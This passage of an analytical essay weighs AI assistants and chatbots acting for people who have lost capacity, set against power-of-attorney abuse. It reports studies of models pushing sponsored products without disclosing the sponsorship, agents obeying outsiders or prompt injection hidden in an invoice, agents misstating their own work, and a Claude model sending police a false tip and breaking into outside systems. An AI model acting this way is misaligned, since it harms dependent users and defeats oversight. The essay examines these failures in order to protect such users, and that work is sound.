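Some people want to go further and let the software decide. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report, discusses "roboagents", chatbots that a patient authorises to make medical decisions if she loses capacity. It considers both a personal AI companion that knows the patient and a chatbot with no training on her values. It calls for legal clarity and ethical guidance, and raises concerns about autonomy, bias, consent, family trust and the well-being of doctors.

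The best reason to allow it is that some people have nobody else. Relatives can also fail under pressure. A participant in the study by Sim and colleagues recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. A chatbot wouldn't panic or stand to inherit. Another participant said she would trust a chatbot over a doctor, or over relatives who wanted her to live no matter what. A third hoped it could spare her children guilt.

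A chatbot's provider may have interests of its own, even if the chatbot doesn't. An insurer that ran one would save money whenever the chatbot refused expensive treatment. And appointing a chatbot that knows nothing about the patient would mean relying on whatever values its training gave it. That seems worse than appointing nobody, because doctors might mistake the chatbot's answers for the patient's.

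Besides reporting the patient's old wishes, a health-care agent has to question the doctors and deal with treatments the patient never considered. She may also have to decide whether a confused patient's refusal should count. If she decides badly, people can demand an explanation from her and a court can replace her. A hospital could switch off a chatbot that decided badly, but that wouldn't hold anyone accountable for the decision.

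The University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Putting AI to the Test* describes how researchers asked five chatbots whether a chatbot could serve as a patient's surrogate. Four responses rejected the idea and the fifth changed the subject. The responses probably reflect how companies trained the chatbots more than any insight into ethics. But Kenneth Goodman, the ethicist on the team, thought a chatbot might qualify if it could convey the patient's likely wishes and not just its own opinion. Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, told the Harvard Gazette in *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* that AI could help with prognosis, but she was less optimistic about using it to work out what somebody would have wanted.

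Sim and colleagues favour making the agent an advocate that presents the patient's values to her family and doctors but doesn't have the final say. This seems the better role. Somebody would still have to decide for patients who have nobody, but a doctor or guardian who has never met the patient would at least have an account of her values.

### A forecast is not permission

Suppose Ruth's bank could predict with 95% accuracy which cheques she would write this month. It still couldn't pay the ones she hadn't signed, because the purpose of her signature is to authorise a payment, not to help the bank guess what she wants. Her signature authorises the payment even if it is out of character.

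The same distinction applies to medical decisions. Funer and Hempeler quote Buchanan and Brock's claim that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A directive is evidence of what the patient wanted, but signing it was also a decision that changes what other people may do. Even an accurate forecast only describes what the patient would probably have decided. Funer and Hempeler therefore rank a patient's explicit wishes above any prediction, and want developers to put more effort into helping people record their wishes while they can.

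Authority doesn't depend on accuracy either. If Ruth appointed her daughter, the daughter may decide even though daughters often guess wrong, because Ruth chose her and she accepted duties that others can enforce. If a model guessed right more often, the daughter would have good reason to listen to it, but it wouldn't gain her right to decide. In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, Annoni (2024) doubts that even a correct prediction respects the autonomy of someone who has lost capacity. He still thinks predictors may be worth building, because they could honour a patient's identity and make the decision easier for her family.

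The hardest case is a patient with no directive and nobody to speak for her. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposal to give an "autonomy algorithm" the authority to decide when no legally authorised surrogate exists. The algorithm may well come closer to her wishes than a stranger who knows nothing about her. But the stranger can read the algorithm's prediction too, so a good prediction should go to whoever decides and doesn't require replacing that person.

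People could come to treat a forecast as binding even if no one had given it that authority. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if a P4 worked well enough, surrogates and doctors might feel morally or legally obliged to follow it. Rid and Wendler's weak default has a similar problem. It gives way if the surrogate objects, so it would never give way for a patient without one. A payment assistant that acts on its forecasts unless someone complains has the same flaw when no one is left to complain.

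The assistant might estimate an 80% chance that Ruth would have accepted the roofer's quote, but it should not pay him the $6,000 deposit on that basis. If her daughter holds a power of attorney, the assistant should show her the messages, including any that suggest Ruth was only being polite, and say that its 80% figure is only an estimate. Under the American power of attorney act, the daughter must follow Ruth's expectations as far as she actually knows them. The messages may give her that knowledge, but a percentage probably wouldn't.

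A forecast can become Ruth's own decision if she adopts it while she has capacity. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve. An assistant could likewise draft financial instructions about repairs, gifts and care costs. The nine cases in which ACPAgent's users came round to the opposite choice are a reason for caution, because a user might approve whatever the assistant drafts. The assistant should ask for Ruth's answer before showing its own, and keep both with the date, so that later readers can see whether she changed her mind and what the assistant had told her first.

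## How powers of attorney are abused

If Ruth's daughter holds a power of attorney, she can overrule the assistant and spend Ruth's savings, and Ruth can't check on her any better than on the assistant. Many people with this power manage a parent's money honestly for years, while others steal it or fail to pay the care home. Courts and researchers have recorded in detail how abusers behave and what they say when caught, but nobody knows what share of people with powers of attorney abuse them.

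### What agents do

Brooke Astor, a New York philanthropist who lived to 105, suffered most kinds of abuse at once. She had Alzheimer's disease and an estate of about $180 million, and her son, Anthony Marshall, held her power of attorney. According to *Overseeing Durable Power of Attorney in Iowa* (2015), he used it to take art from her apartment, charge her for his own expenses and give himself a $1 million raise. He isolated her, closed as many of her houses as he could and dismissed the staff. He used other kinds of deception to have her will altered, cutting out charities she had meant to support. A court convicted him in 2009 on 14 counts, including grand larceny.

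An ordinary family has less to take, but the theft can be harder to trace. *Abuse of Power of Attorney* (Vincenti and Ehmke, 2021) quotes members of real families under false names. In one family, Hilary and her sister were agents for their parents. Hilary's husband, Eddie, took tools from her father's workshop and sold the truck, the camper, a tractor and some hay wagons. He had a cheque for one sale, and the rest were in cash without receipts.

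Some agents take money openly and call it a gift or a fee. *Exploring financial abuse as a feature of family life* (Dalley, Gilhooly and colleagues, 2017) analysed 34 cases from 2015 in the Court of Protection, which decides matters for people who lack mental capacity in England and Wales. Agents there may make gifts only to charities or on customary occasions, and only of a reasonable size. At least 10 of the cases involved improper gifts or allegations of them. One son charged his mother £400 a day for visiting her and acting as her agent.

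An agent can also arrange to receive the principal's money when the principal dies. While Hilary's mother was in hospital, Hilary got her to sign papers making Hilary and Eddie joint owners of a savings account, so the money would pass straight to them on her mother's death. They also got her to sign a new power of attorney that added Eddie as an agent. Several of the 16 experts interviewed for *Addressing Power of Attorney Abuse* (Keilitz, Hannaford-Agor and Hann, 2013), a National Center for State Courts study, thought that pressure on the principal was more widespread than fraudulent documents. A power of attorney generally needs only a signature and a notary, so a relative may also get one from someone who no longer understands it.

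An agent can also keep the principal's money by neglecting to pay for the principal's care. The Office of the Public Guardian registers powers of attorney in England and Wales and investigates complaints about them. Its *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) describes agents who made large gifts from the principal's funds while the principal fell into debt and suffered significant injuries from lack of care. Of the 21 care-home residents in the cases that Dalley and colleagues studied, 10 had unpaid fees, and 8 of those 10 cases showed signs of financial abuse. Isolation makes neglect easier to conceal because, for example, a housekeeper who has lost her job won't see that the fridge is empty.

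### Miss Buckley's niece

*The Public Guardian v C* (2013), a Court of Protection judgment, describes one case in enough detail to show who could have noticed what. Miss Buckley, born in 1931, had several strokes and developed dementia. She had signed a lasting power of attorney, the English equivalent of a durable power of attorney, appointing her niece.

| Date | What happened | Who could have noticed |
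|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | Miss Buckley makes her niece her only agent and names no replacement | Her solicitor and her friend Shirley |
| January 2011 to June 2012 | The niece withdraws £72,000 for a reptile-breeding business, and cash withdrawals at one stage reach £300 a day | The building society |
| April 2011 | Miss Buckley's house sells for £279,000 | Shirley and the solicitors handling the sale |
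| July 2011 to October 2012 | The niece doesn't visit the nursing home, according to its staff | The staff, and Shirley, who came every week |
| August 2012 | Miss Buckley says she doesn't trust her niece | An official visitor and the home's manager |

None of these people knew everything that was happening. The staff knew that the niece stayed away but not what she was spending. Shirley had arranged for the building society to pay the nursing home every month, so the home had no unpaid bill to ask about. An AI assistant that paid Ruth's care home on time could remove the same warning sign while somebody emptied the account.

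Withdrawals of £300 a day come to £2,100 a week, more than twice the nursing home's fee of £985. The building society noticed, and its investigators alerted social services in April 2012, 15 months after the niece could begin using the power. The Office of the Public Guardian received a complaint that month, but the court didn't suspend the niece's authority until 23 October. It then froze the accounts except for care fees and ordered her to explain every transaction.

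Miss Buckley told the visitor that her niece came only when she wanted money. The manager thought Miss Buckley's memory of some matters was quite reliable, but the visitor and a doctor concluded that she lacked the capacity to revoke the power or to make her niece account for the money. Her protest therefore couldn't end her niece's authority, but the judge took it into account when he ended that authority in January 2013.

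By then the investigator had traced at least £87,682 to the reptile venture and £43,317 to the niece's personal use, a total of £131,000, or about two and a half years of nursing-home fees. The niece denied doing anything wrong. She said that her aunt loved animals and would have been happy with the investment, from which the niece herself stood to gain. The judge replied that an agent may not do something with a principal's money just because the principal would have done it. The niece had taken no qualified advice and had invested in her own business and in her own name. She also said that her aunt had permitted the personal spending, but agreed that her aunt could no longer manage money.

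### How often it happens

No source gives a reliable rate of abuse per power of attorney. Keilitz and colleagues explained in 2013 that most American criminal justice agencies don't count financial crimes against older people separately, and don't distinguish abuse of a power from credit card fraud or identity theft. The number of powers is also unknown, because American law rarely requires anyone to register them. Bolkan, Teaster and colleagues wrote in *Abuse of Vulnerable Older Adults by Designated Surrogate Decision Makers* (2020) that there were still no reliable data on the nature or extent of abuse by surrogates. Ries, Tsihlis and Somes find in *Preventing Financial Elder Abuse* (2026) that a lack of evidence still seriously hinders reform in Australia.

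Population surveys give the best figures for financial exploitation in general. *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults* (Peterson, Burnes and colleagues, 2014) surveyed a random sample of 4,156 people aged 60 and over in New York State and found that 2.7% had been exploited in the past year and 4.7% at some point. People who needed help with at least one task, such as shopping or managing money, were about 1.7 times as likely as others to report having been exploited in the past year. But the survey included only cognitively intact people living in the community, so it missed most of the people for whom durable powers matter most. It also counted exploitation whether or not anyone had used a power of attorney.

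Banks detect some exploitation that surveys miss. In 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published an analysis of 180,000 suspicious activity reports about the exploitation of older people, which financial firms had filed with the government between 2013 and 2017. Orrick's *CFPB studies elder financial abuse reported in SARs* (2019) notes that yearly filings quadrupled over the period, to 63,500, and that older people lost $34,200 on average. According to AARP, the reports identified strangers as responsible in 51% of cases and people the victim knew in 36%, and the biggest losses involved fiduciaries. Fiduciaries include guardians and trustees as well as agents under a power of attorney. The reports record only firms' suspicions, and some of the increase in filings may come from firms paying more attention.

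Other studies examine how often known cases of abuse involved a power of attorney. Ries and colleagues cite estimates that one was involved in 50% to 85% of cases of financial abuse of older Australians. Bolkan and colleagues collected more than 400 cases of abuse that protective services had confirmed in six American counties. In 47% of them, the abuser was a surrogate or claimed to be one, and most of those surrogates held a power of attorney.

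These percentages don't show how risky it is to sign a power of attorney, because they leave out the powers that are never abused. Suppose 50,000 people in a city have powers of attorney, and 60% of the financial abuse cases among older residents involve one. If there are 1,000 cases, agents have abused 600 of the powers, or 1.2%. If there are 5,000 cases, they have abused 3,000, or 6%.

Asking people who have dealt with agents doesn't reliably show how common abuse is either. In a 1994 survey that *Overseeing Durable Power of Attorney in Iowa* describes, 66% of 410 legal and ageing-services professionals had come across abuse of a durable power. But a lawyer with hundreds of clients would answer yes after seeing a single case. For *Understanding Risk and Protective Factors for Elder Family Financial Exploitation*, Vincenti and Chapman (2019) interviewed 48 people whose families included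 an agent, and 18 alleged exploitation. Interviews like these are useful for learning how abuse develops, but people with a grievance may be more willing to take part.

In England and Wales, the number of lasting powers of attorney is known because an agent can't act under one until the Office of the Public Guardian has registered it. The register held 10,620,245 in March 2026. Over the preceding year, the office received 13,183 concerns, 17% more than the year before, and accepted 3,645 for investigation. Of the 2,982 investigations it closed, 13% led to court action and 5% to an alternative, such as asking for revised accounts. The other 82% needed no further action, either because the investigation had resolved the problem or because it found no evidence of one.

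Dividing concerns by registered powers gives about 1.2 per 1,000, but this can't be the rate of abuse. Many of those powers belong to healthy people whose agents have never used them, and some of the concerns were about court-appointed deputies, the English equivalent of conservators. Most abuse is probably never reported to the office. *Responding to Older Adult Maltreatment*, which draws on the wider New York research project, reports that about one case of financial exploitation reached the authorities for every 44 that older people described to researchers. To get a usable rate, somebody would have to draw a random sample of powers in use and check the accounts behind each one.

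### Why people with a power might report less abuse

One large survey seems to show that powers of attorney protect people. *Elder abuse in Australia* (Australian Institute of Family Studies, 2022) reports on a 2020 survey of 7,000 people aged 65 and over. Among those with an active enduring power of attorney, the Australian term for a durable one, 13% had experienced some form of elder abuse, compared with 17% of those without a power and 15% of those whose power was no longer active.

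Powers of attorney may themselves reduce abuse. A competent daughter appointed as attorney can deal with the bank for the principal, and relatives who want money may find her harder to pressure. But the same survey gives a reason to doubt that this explains the whole difference. People with a will also reported less abuse than people without one, 14% compared with 20%, and a will can hardly protect its maker from abuse because it has no effect until she dies. More likely, people who make wills differ from people who don't. The survey found that poorer people and those from minority cultural and language backgrounds were less likely to have either document. People whose relatives are untrustworthy may also never appoint an attorney.

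The survey also left out residents of care homes, and people with advanced dementia are unlikely to have answered it. Many of the principals who did answer could presumably still manage their own money and had agents with little to do. They could revoke a power if they saw something wrong, which might be one reason the group with inactive powers reported more abuse. Theft by an agent would have gone unrecorded if the principal never looked at her statements. The survey covered all forms of abuse, including non-financial abuse. Its results are reasonable evidence that signing a power is not reckless, but weak evidence of what happens after the principal loses capacity.

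### The conditions that recur

Secrecy comes up in almost every account of abuse. Hilary's sister was also an agent, yet she spent months pressing Hilary about the savings account before she learned whose names were on it. Crittenden, Bobitt and colleagues interviewed 31 relatives in 24 families that had experienced exploitation for *Power of Attorney Factors and Conditions Influencing Elder Family Financial Exploitation* (2023). The relatives complained that nobody had been open about the power of attorney, that lawyers had conflicts of interest with the agents, and that some lawyers seemed incompetent. These are one side's accounts of family quarrels, but an agent with nothing to hide can easily show a relative the statements.

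Mixed finances don't always begin with greed, but they make it impossible to tell later whose money went where. In *The Public Guardian v JO* (2025), another Court of Protection case, a mother who provided much of her disabled daughter's care was also her deputy. The Public Guardian told her in 2014 to open a separate account for her daughter's money. She still hadn't done so after several reminders, and at the hearing she agreed that nobody could say whose money was whose. Her daughter's income exceeded her spending each month, but there was no record of the surplus and no savings. Unlike an ordinary agent, the mother had to report every year, but some of her reports were more than a year late, which delayed discovery of the problem.

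Agents who expect to inherit may feel that they are only taking their own money early. Ries and colleagues call this "inheritance impatience". In one case that Dalley and colleagues studied, a brother and sister had each taken about £20,000 from their mother's account. According to the investigator, they regarded it as their inheritance and felt free to use it while she was alive. The son who charged for his visits argued that his mother's estate needed no protection because it was effectively his. An heir also gains from every pound that an agent doesn't spend on care, and Ruth's daughter is a likely heir.

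Agents often don't know their duties, and it can be hard to tell ignorance from dishonesty. Ries and colleagues describe a niece in Western Australia who spent more than A$300,000 of her aunt's money on a granny flat on the niece's own land. She cared for her aunt well and meant her to live there, but the niece would have benefited most, and her aunt had never agreed to it. They also cite a national survey in which many Australians wrongly believed that agents could decide for themselves what their duties were. Other agents claim ignorance only after an investigator contacts them. One son said he hadn't realised that his mother's money had to be in an account under her name, but the judge didn't believe him. Judge Denzil Lush heard this case and 31 of the other 33 in the same study, so the study's distinction between confusion and theft largely reflects one judge's decisions.

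Finally, the victim often can't complain. Miss Buckley tried to, but she needed a building society and a public office to take up her case. But *Overseeing Durable Power of Attorney in Iowa* cites a finding that more than half of the principals whose agents victimised them were competent. They could have revoked the power, but a mother, for example, may not notice what her son is doing, may not believe it, or may not want to report him.

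Relatives who complain on a victim's behalf can suffer badly for it. For *Concerned Family Members' Help-Seeking in Elder Family Financial Exploitation*, Kilaberia and Stum (2020) interviewed 28 such relatives and heard about legal bills, lost sleep, time off work, threats and physical abuse. Complaining also doesn't always stop the abuse. In almost a quarter of the cases that Bolkan and colleagues collected, protective services had already confirmed an earlier report.

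### How much burden safeguards may impose

Many lawyers conclude from this that the law requires too little oversight of agents. Mann, in *It's Not Ok, Boomer*, argues for supervising agents and recording powers of attorney on a central register, without overburdening agents or older people. *Overseeing Durable Power of Attorney in Iowa* also recommends registration, and would require more people to report suspected abuse. The case for such rules is strong because once the principal can no longer dismiss a dishonest agent, no one is required to check how the agent uses the principal's money.

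The experts Keilitz and colleagues interviewed agreed that abuse was serious, but they wanted powers of attorney to stay cheap and easy to make. If relatives face intrusive monitoring and accusations from jealous siblings, fewer will agree to serve, and more people will end up under guardianship. Registration costs money and can embarrass the principal. For example, registering a springing power when it takes effect would announce that she has lost capacity. Registration might also help a thief, since a registered document looks as if someone has checked it. Ries and colleagues worry that complicated formalities will lead some older people to rely on informal arrangements instead of signing anything, such as handing a nephew a bank card, which may be riskier.

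Investigations can also hurt honest agents. *The Public Guardian and applications to revoke lasting powers of attorney*, published in Local Government Lawyer, describes a case in which a woman's agents disputed what a council was charging for her care home. The council reported them to the Public Guardian, who investigated and asked the court to revoke their powers. The court criticised the investigator and ordered the Public Guardian to pay half of the agents' legal costs. Even an investigation that finds nothing is hard on an agent, because the average one in England and Wales now takes 198 working days, or more than nine months, against a target of 70 working days.

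The disagreement is partly about quantities nobody has measured. Suppose 1,000 people are about to sign powers of attorney, and agents will rob 30 of them. A new rule would prevent 10 of the thefts but put 50 people off signing. It would do more good than harm only if going without a power is, on average, less than a fifth as bad as being robbed by an agent. If the rule put off only 5 people, it would be easy to defend. Ries and colleagues suggest comparing Australian states, whose laws differ. New South Wales, for example, requires a qualified witness to explain the document to the principal, but nobody knows whether this reduces abuse.

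Experience in England is evidence against the claim that any extra burden will drive people away. Registration is compulsory there and carries a fee, yet the Office of the Public Guardian received 1,589,500 applications in 2025–26. Applications didn't dip after the fee rose in November 2025, though the rise was too small to be a strong test. We can't tell from these figures how many people would have signed if the process were free and simple. But with more than ten million powers registered, compulsory registration doesn't appear to have made them unpopular.

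Registration didn't protect Miss Buckley, though. A solicitor witnessed her signature and completed the required certificate, and her friend was to be told when anyone applied to register the power. The theft came after all of these formalities. Stricter signing rules may stop someone like Hilary from getting a signature at a hospital bedside, but they do little about a niece who seems honest at the signing and starts stealing a year later. Rules for the period after signing should put the work on the agent and begin when the principal can no longer check what the agent does. A healthy person would then have no extra forms to fill in. Some of the people she asks to serve might refuse because of the added work, which would be a problem for Ruth, who has only a daughter and a neighbour to ask.

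## How an AI assistant goes wrong when its user is not watching

Ruth's assistant has no debts or business to fund and expects no inheritance, so some of the main reasons relatives steal don't apply to it. Other causes of abuse still do. Hardly anyone but the user sees what an assistant does, and a user who can't complain about abuse is no safer with an assistant than with a relative.

Other people can use the assistant to get money. Its provider may earn a commission on what it buys, a relative may know the password, and a fraudster may trick it. The assistant can also do harm when nobody intends it, by following an instruction that no longer makes sense.

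### When the provider profits

A conflict of interest arises when whoever chooses for Ruth gains from one of the options. Suppose her home insurance comes up for renewal while she is in hospital. The assistant renews it for $2,400 with a company that pays the assistant's provider a commission, although another company offers the same cover for $1,300. The house is still insured, so nothing looks wrong.

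In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The company's instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't require it. When the choice was between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. But when Claude 4.5 Opus recommended a sponsored option in a related test, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

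Some of the sponsors in these tests were payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models. Two older OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 of 1,000. The instructions told the models to promote the sponsors, so the result shows that the models obeyed the provider, not that they favored profit themselves. Users are still at risk, because the provider writes the instructions.

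These experiments don't show how often real providers give such instructions. Advertising has reached the outside services that agents consult, though so far on a small scale. In November 2026, *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined services that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI agents to outside tools. It found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 openly accessible connections, or 0.57%. Only 9.3% of the ads collected carried an explicit sponsored label, and 65% of the links hid their destination. Questions that showed an intention to buy brought up different ads, but these were no better labelled.

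The true share may be higher, since the researchers couldn't examine services that require a login. However, many of the ads were affiliate links, which earn a commission on a sale but don't necessarily change which product comes first. Still, the findings mean that an honest provider's assistant can pass on a paid recommendation without the provider knowing. Advertising rules assume that a person sees the label next to the ad, but here a model reads the label and may leave it out of its answer. If the assistant is buying for Ruth, it may make the purchase without writing an answer for anyone to read.

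### When a relative or carer takes control

An agent has been captured when someone other than the principal directs it for their own ends. Ruth's daughter helped set up the assistant and may well know the password. She could sign in as Ruth, raise her own monthly payment from $400 to $1,500, and tell the assistant to leave the change out of the weekly summary. The neighbour, who has a key to the house, could do the same from Ruth's phone. Hilary needed her mother's signature to get at the savings account, and Miss Buckley's niece needed a registered document, but someone with Ruth's password needs neither.

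Families also share passwords for good reasons. When a daughter signs in to her mother's account, the assistant can't tell whether she means to pay the care home or steal from her mother, at least until she moves the money. If the assistant refused everyone but Ruth, it would shut out the person most likely to help her.

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, explains why agents are easy to capture. An AI agent has no reliable way to verify who is giving an instruction. It processes a stranger's message much as it does its user's, and its training rewards it for responding to both. The paper describes tests by Shapira and others in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and Social Security numbers after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. One agent recognised that it should consult its owner about an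 outsider's request involving files, but complied without doing so.

These cases show what can happen, but not how often. Still, urgency is an especially poor way to tell whether a request for money is honest after a stroke. The clinic's request for $20,000 this week or the neighbour's request for $900 today could be genuine.

### When a fraudster deceives it

A fraudster doesn't need a password if he can get the assistant to read something. He may lie, for example by sending an email in the hospital's name with new bank details for Ruth's bill. Or he may use prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in material the assistant will read as part of its work. An invoice for roof repairs might look ordinary to a person but contain white text on a white background, with instructions for any AI system to pay at once and archive the message.

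In tests described by Cheong and colleagues, agents obeyed hostile instructions in a document that outsiders could edit, then attacked other agents, removed users and sent unauthorised emails. In another case, someone gained administrator access just by using a fake display name in a new chat. Companies now train models to prioritise some sources of instructions over others and have built defences against hidden commands, but Cheong and colleagues report that deployed systems still fail in these ways.

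Ordinary false advertising can also influence an assistant's choices. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products. When every product had the same specifications, the models always chose a well-known brand. Marketing text that appealed to authority, including invented clinical evidence, could overturn that preference, with about the same effect as adding 0.17 stars to a product's rating. The effect is modest, but a seller could easily use such text to promote supplements for stroke patients to an assistant like Ruth's, which buys her medicine.

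### When the instruction is out of date

An outdated instruction is one that the principal gave for good reasons that no longer hold. Ruth once told the assistant to decline any appointment before ten in the morning because she slept badly. After her stroke, the hospital offers her a follow-up scan at 8.30, and the assistant declines it, although nobody has deceived the assistant or gains from its decision.

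Mittal and colleagues list 23 types of failure, including one in which an agent keeps to a plan after events have invalidated it. This type made up only 35 of the 6,623 failures they extracted from Reddit posts, or 0.5%. The low figure is reassuring for programmers, whose tasks often finish before much can change, but it is a poor guide to how often agents will fail this way when their instructions run for years. Aviation researchers have studied the same mistake in pilots, who may continue with a flight plan after the weather has worsened.

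Making agents more obedient won't solve this problem, because they would also carry out Ruth's old instructions more dependably. Agents may already be getting more obedient. Between January 2025 and June 2026, failures to follow instructions or agreed plans fell from 31% to 21% of the failures that users reported, though the drop may partly reflect growth in other kinds of failure.

Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that an assistant should decide whether to act before it decides how. In this theoretical account, when something triggers a standing instruction, the agent should weigh the current situation, its authority and its own uncertainty before acting, and it may decide to ask or wait instead. This would help with the scan, but it would also let an assistant set aside instructions that Ruth still cares about, based on a guess about how her life has changed.

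### What a competent user would catch

While Ruth is well, she can correct all of these failures without knowing anything about AI. She knows what she paid last year, whether she ordered something and how she slept.

| Failure | What Ruth would notice if she were well | What happens after the stroke |
|---|---|---|
| The provider profits | The insurance costs far more than last year | The payment clears and nobody compares prices |
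| A relative takes control | A payment or a change of settings that she didn't request | The request looks like hers |
| A fraudster deceives it | She never hired this roofer | The assistant pays, then files the invoice |
| An instruction is out of date | She needs the scan more than the sleep | The assistant declines and the hospital offers the slot to someone else |

A user can sometimes correct an assistant with a short request. When Maier and colleagues added a request for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across their ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. A user could presumably make the request a standing instruction, which would protect her for longer. But she has to think of it while she is well, and Maier and colleagues don't expect this kind of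 awareness to solve the problem with payday lenders.

The 73 experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed also said they had responded to agents' failures, or would respond, by rewriting instructions, taking away permissions and checking the work by hand. These remedies all require a user who is paying attention. One user had learned to read the changes to the code rather than rely on the agent's summary. This habit is sensible, because about one in ten of the reported failures involved an agent misstating what it had done. Another 4% involved an agent taking a consequential step without asking.

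Even competent users miss or forget a lot. Before they saw any examples, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific time when an agent had failed them in this way. Two-thirds of the group were aged 25 to 34, 3% were over 55, and nearly half worked in software engineering, so older users with less technical experience may well notice fewer failures. The Reddit posts have a more basic limitation, because they include only failures that somebody noticed and cared enough to write about. They therefore provide almost no evidence about users like Ruth.

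### A false tip to the police

An incident in Philadelphia shows how long a mistake can last when nobody is looking for it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several kinds of unintended action that its Claude models took on real websites, including exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and bypassing restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. In another case, a model sent a police force a false tip about an unsolved killing.

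*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an automated Anthropic test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the company said "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". On a page about a homicide, the model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the website contained no description.

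Claude sent the false tip on 18 July. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, though those dates are 81 days apart. The tip did little harm because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic described the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal.

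A test on random web pages is very different from paying an old woman's bills, and most home assistants will never do anything as strange as sending a false tip. The 81-day delay is more relevant, because the website had the tip in its records the whole time and Anthropic could examine what its model had done. A false tip is also sent only once, whereas a wrong monthly payment would have gone out two or three times in that period.

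Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows what a proper search involves. It covers four occasions when Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. In August the company discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no other cases as serious. The records were very useful once somebody decided to search them, but nobody has decided to search the records of Ruth's assistant.

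### Fiduciary duties for AI assistants

Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers owe fiduciary duties because their clients can't easily check their work. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that conversational AI should meet a similar standard, since companies design it to feel like a trusted adviser and people tell it about their health and money. An assistant would have to act in good faith for the user's benefit, protect the user's private information and disclose conflicts of interest. For example, if a platform had taken money from payday lenders, it would have to disclose this to a user who asked about business loans. If a conflict were serious enough, the assistant should decline to advise.

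One objection is that an assistant is a tool, like a hammer, and can't owe anyone a duty. Erickson replies that the companies that design and deploy the assistant can owe the duty. Another objection is that an assistant devoted to the user's best interests would start refusing her requests, such as one for advice about vaping. Erickson answers that it should act as an adviser, warning the user but usually leaving the choice to her.

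The disclosure rule and the answer about vaping both assume the user can respond. Telling Ruth about a commission doesn't help if she can't read the message, and she can't weigh a warning either. Only the stricter parts of the proposal would do much to protect her, which would require the provider to give up the commission or the assistant to stay out of the decision.

Cheong and colleagues doubt that AI agents can meet fiduciary standards at all. They examine four duties in American agency law:

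- Loyalty means acting only for the principal, but the companies that train, host and adapt a model all shape what it does.
- Disclosure means telling the principal what she would want to know. A model's explanation of its reasoning often doesn't match how it reached the answer, and one agent reported deleting names that it could still access.
- Care means doing the job as competently as a reasonable agent would. Courts judge a broker against other brokers, but no comparable standard exists for AI agents.
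- Obedience means following lawful instructions and refusing unlawful ones. Current agents fail at both.

Nor would they want an agent with perfect loyalty to its user, because it might ignore safety rules in order to serve him.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Erickson wants companies to accept duties, and Cheong and colleagues also want the law to put responsibility on the companies behind an agent. Cheong and colleagues suggest dividing duties among those companies by statute, as American law already does for investment advisers and the firms that hold clients' assets. They also consider making companies liable for certain harms without proof of fault, and shifting the burden of proof to whoever controls the evidence. Shifting the burden of proof suits Ruth particularly well, because she may never be able to testify about what she asked for.

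It is harder to say whether a company can promise loyalty and care when its software doesn't reliably provide them. Hospitals make a similar promise even though their nurses sometimes make mistakes, but a hospital knows roughly what a competent nurse does and can discipline one who steals. A provider could at least promise not to take commissions on purchases its assistant makes for people who can't supervise it, since keeping that promise doesn't depend on how well the model reasons.

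### The case for trusting the assistant

An assistant has advantages over many relatives. It doesn't get tired, fall into debt or decide that it deserves a reward for helping. It can pay the care home on the first of every month for ten years. If a grandson asks for a loan in tears, it can refuse without damaging a family relationship of its own. Relatives who steal often keep no accounts, while software can record every payment and the message that prompted it. In the case of the mother who mixed her daughter's money with her own, such a record would have shown how much belonged to each of them.

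There is some evidence that models can put a user's interests ahead of a sponsor's. In the flight experiments, Wu and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Opus with extended reasoning never recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users. The wide differences between models also suggest that disloyalty isn't inevitable and that companies can choose to reduce it.

Cheong and colleagues cite an evaluation of 14 leading agents which found that 18 months of gains in accuracy hadn't made them more reliable. An agent that could do a task often failed when it tried again. An agent's refusals are also less dependable than they seem if calling a request "urgent" can get around them. Records of the agent's work help only if the system generates them, because the agent's own account may be wrong.

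Nobody has a reliable rate of losses for relatives who do this job, let alone for AI assistants, so there is no good comparison between the two. An assistant is probably safer than an unreliable relative for fixed payments to known companies. It is weaker when somebody asks for money and gives a reason, which is when an honest relative with some common sense is most useful.

### One fault, thousands of users

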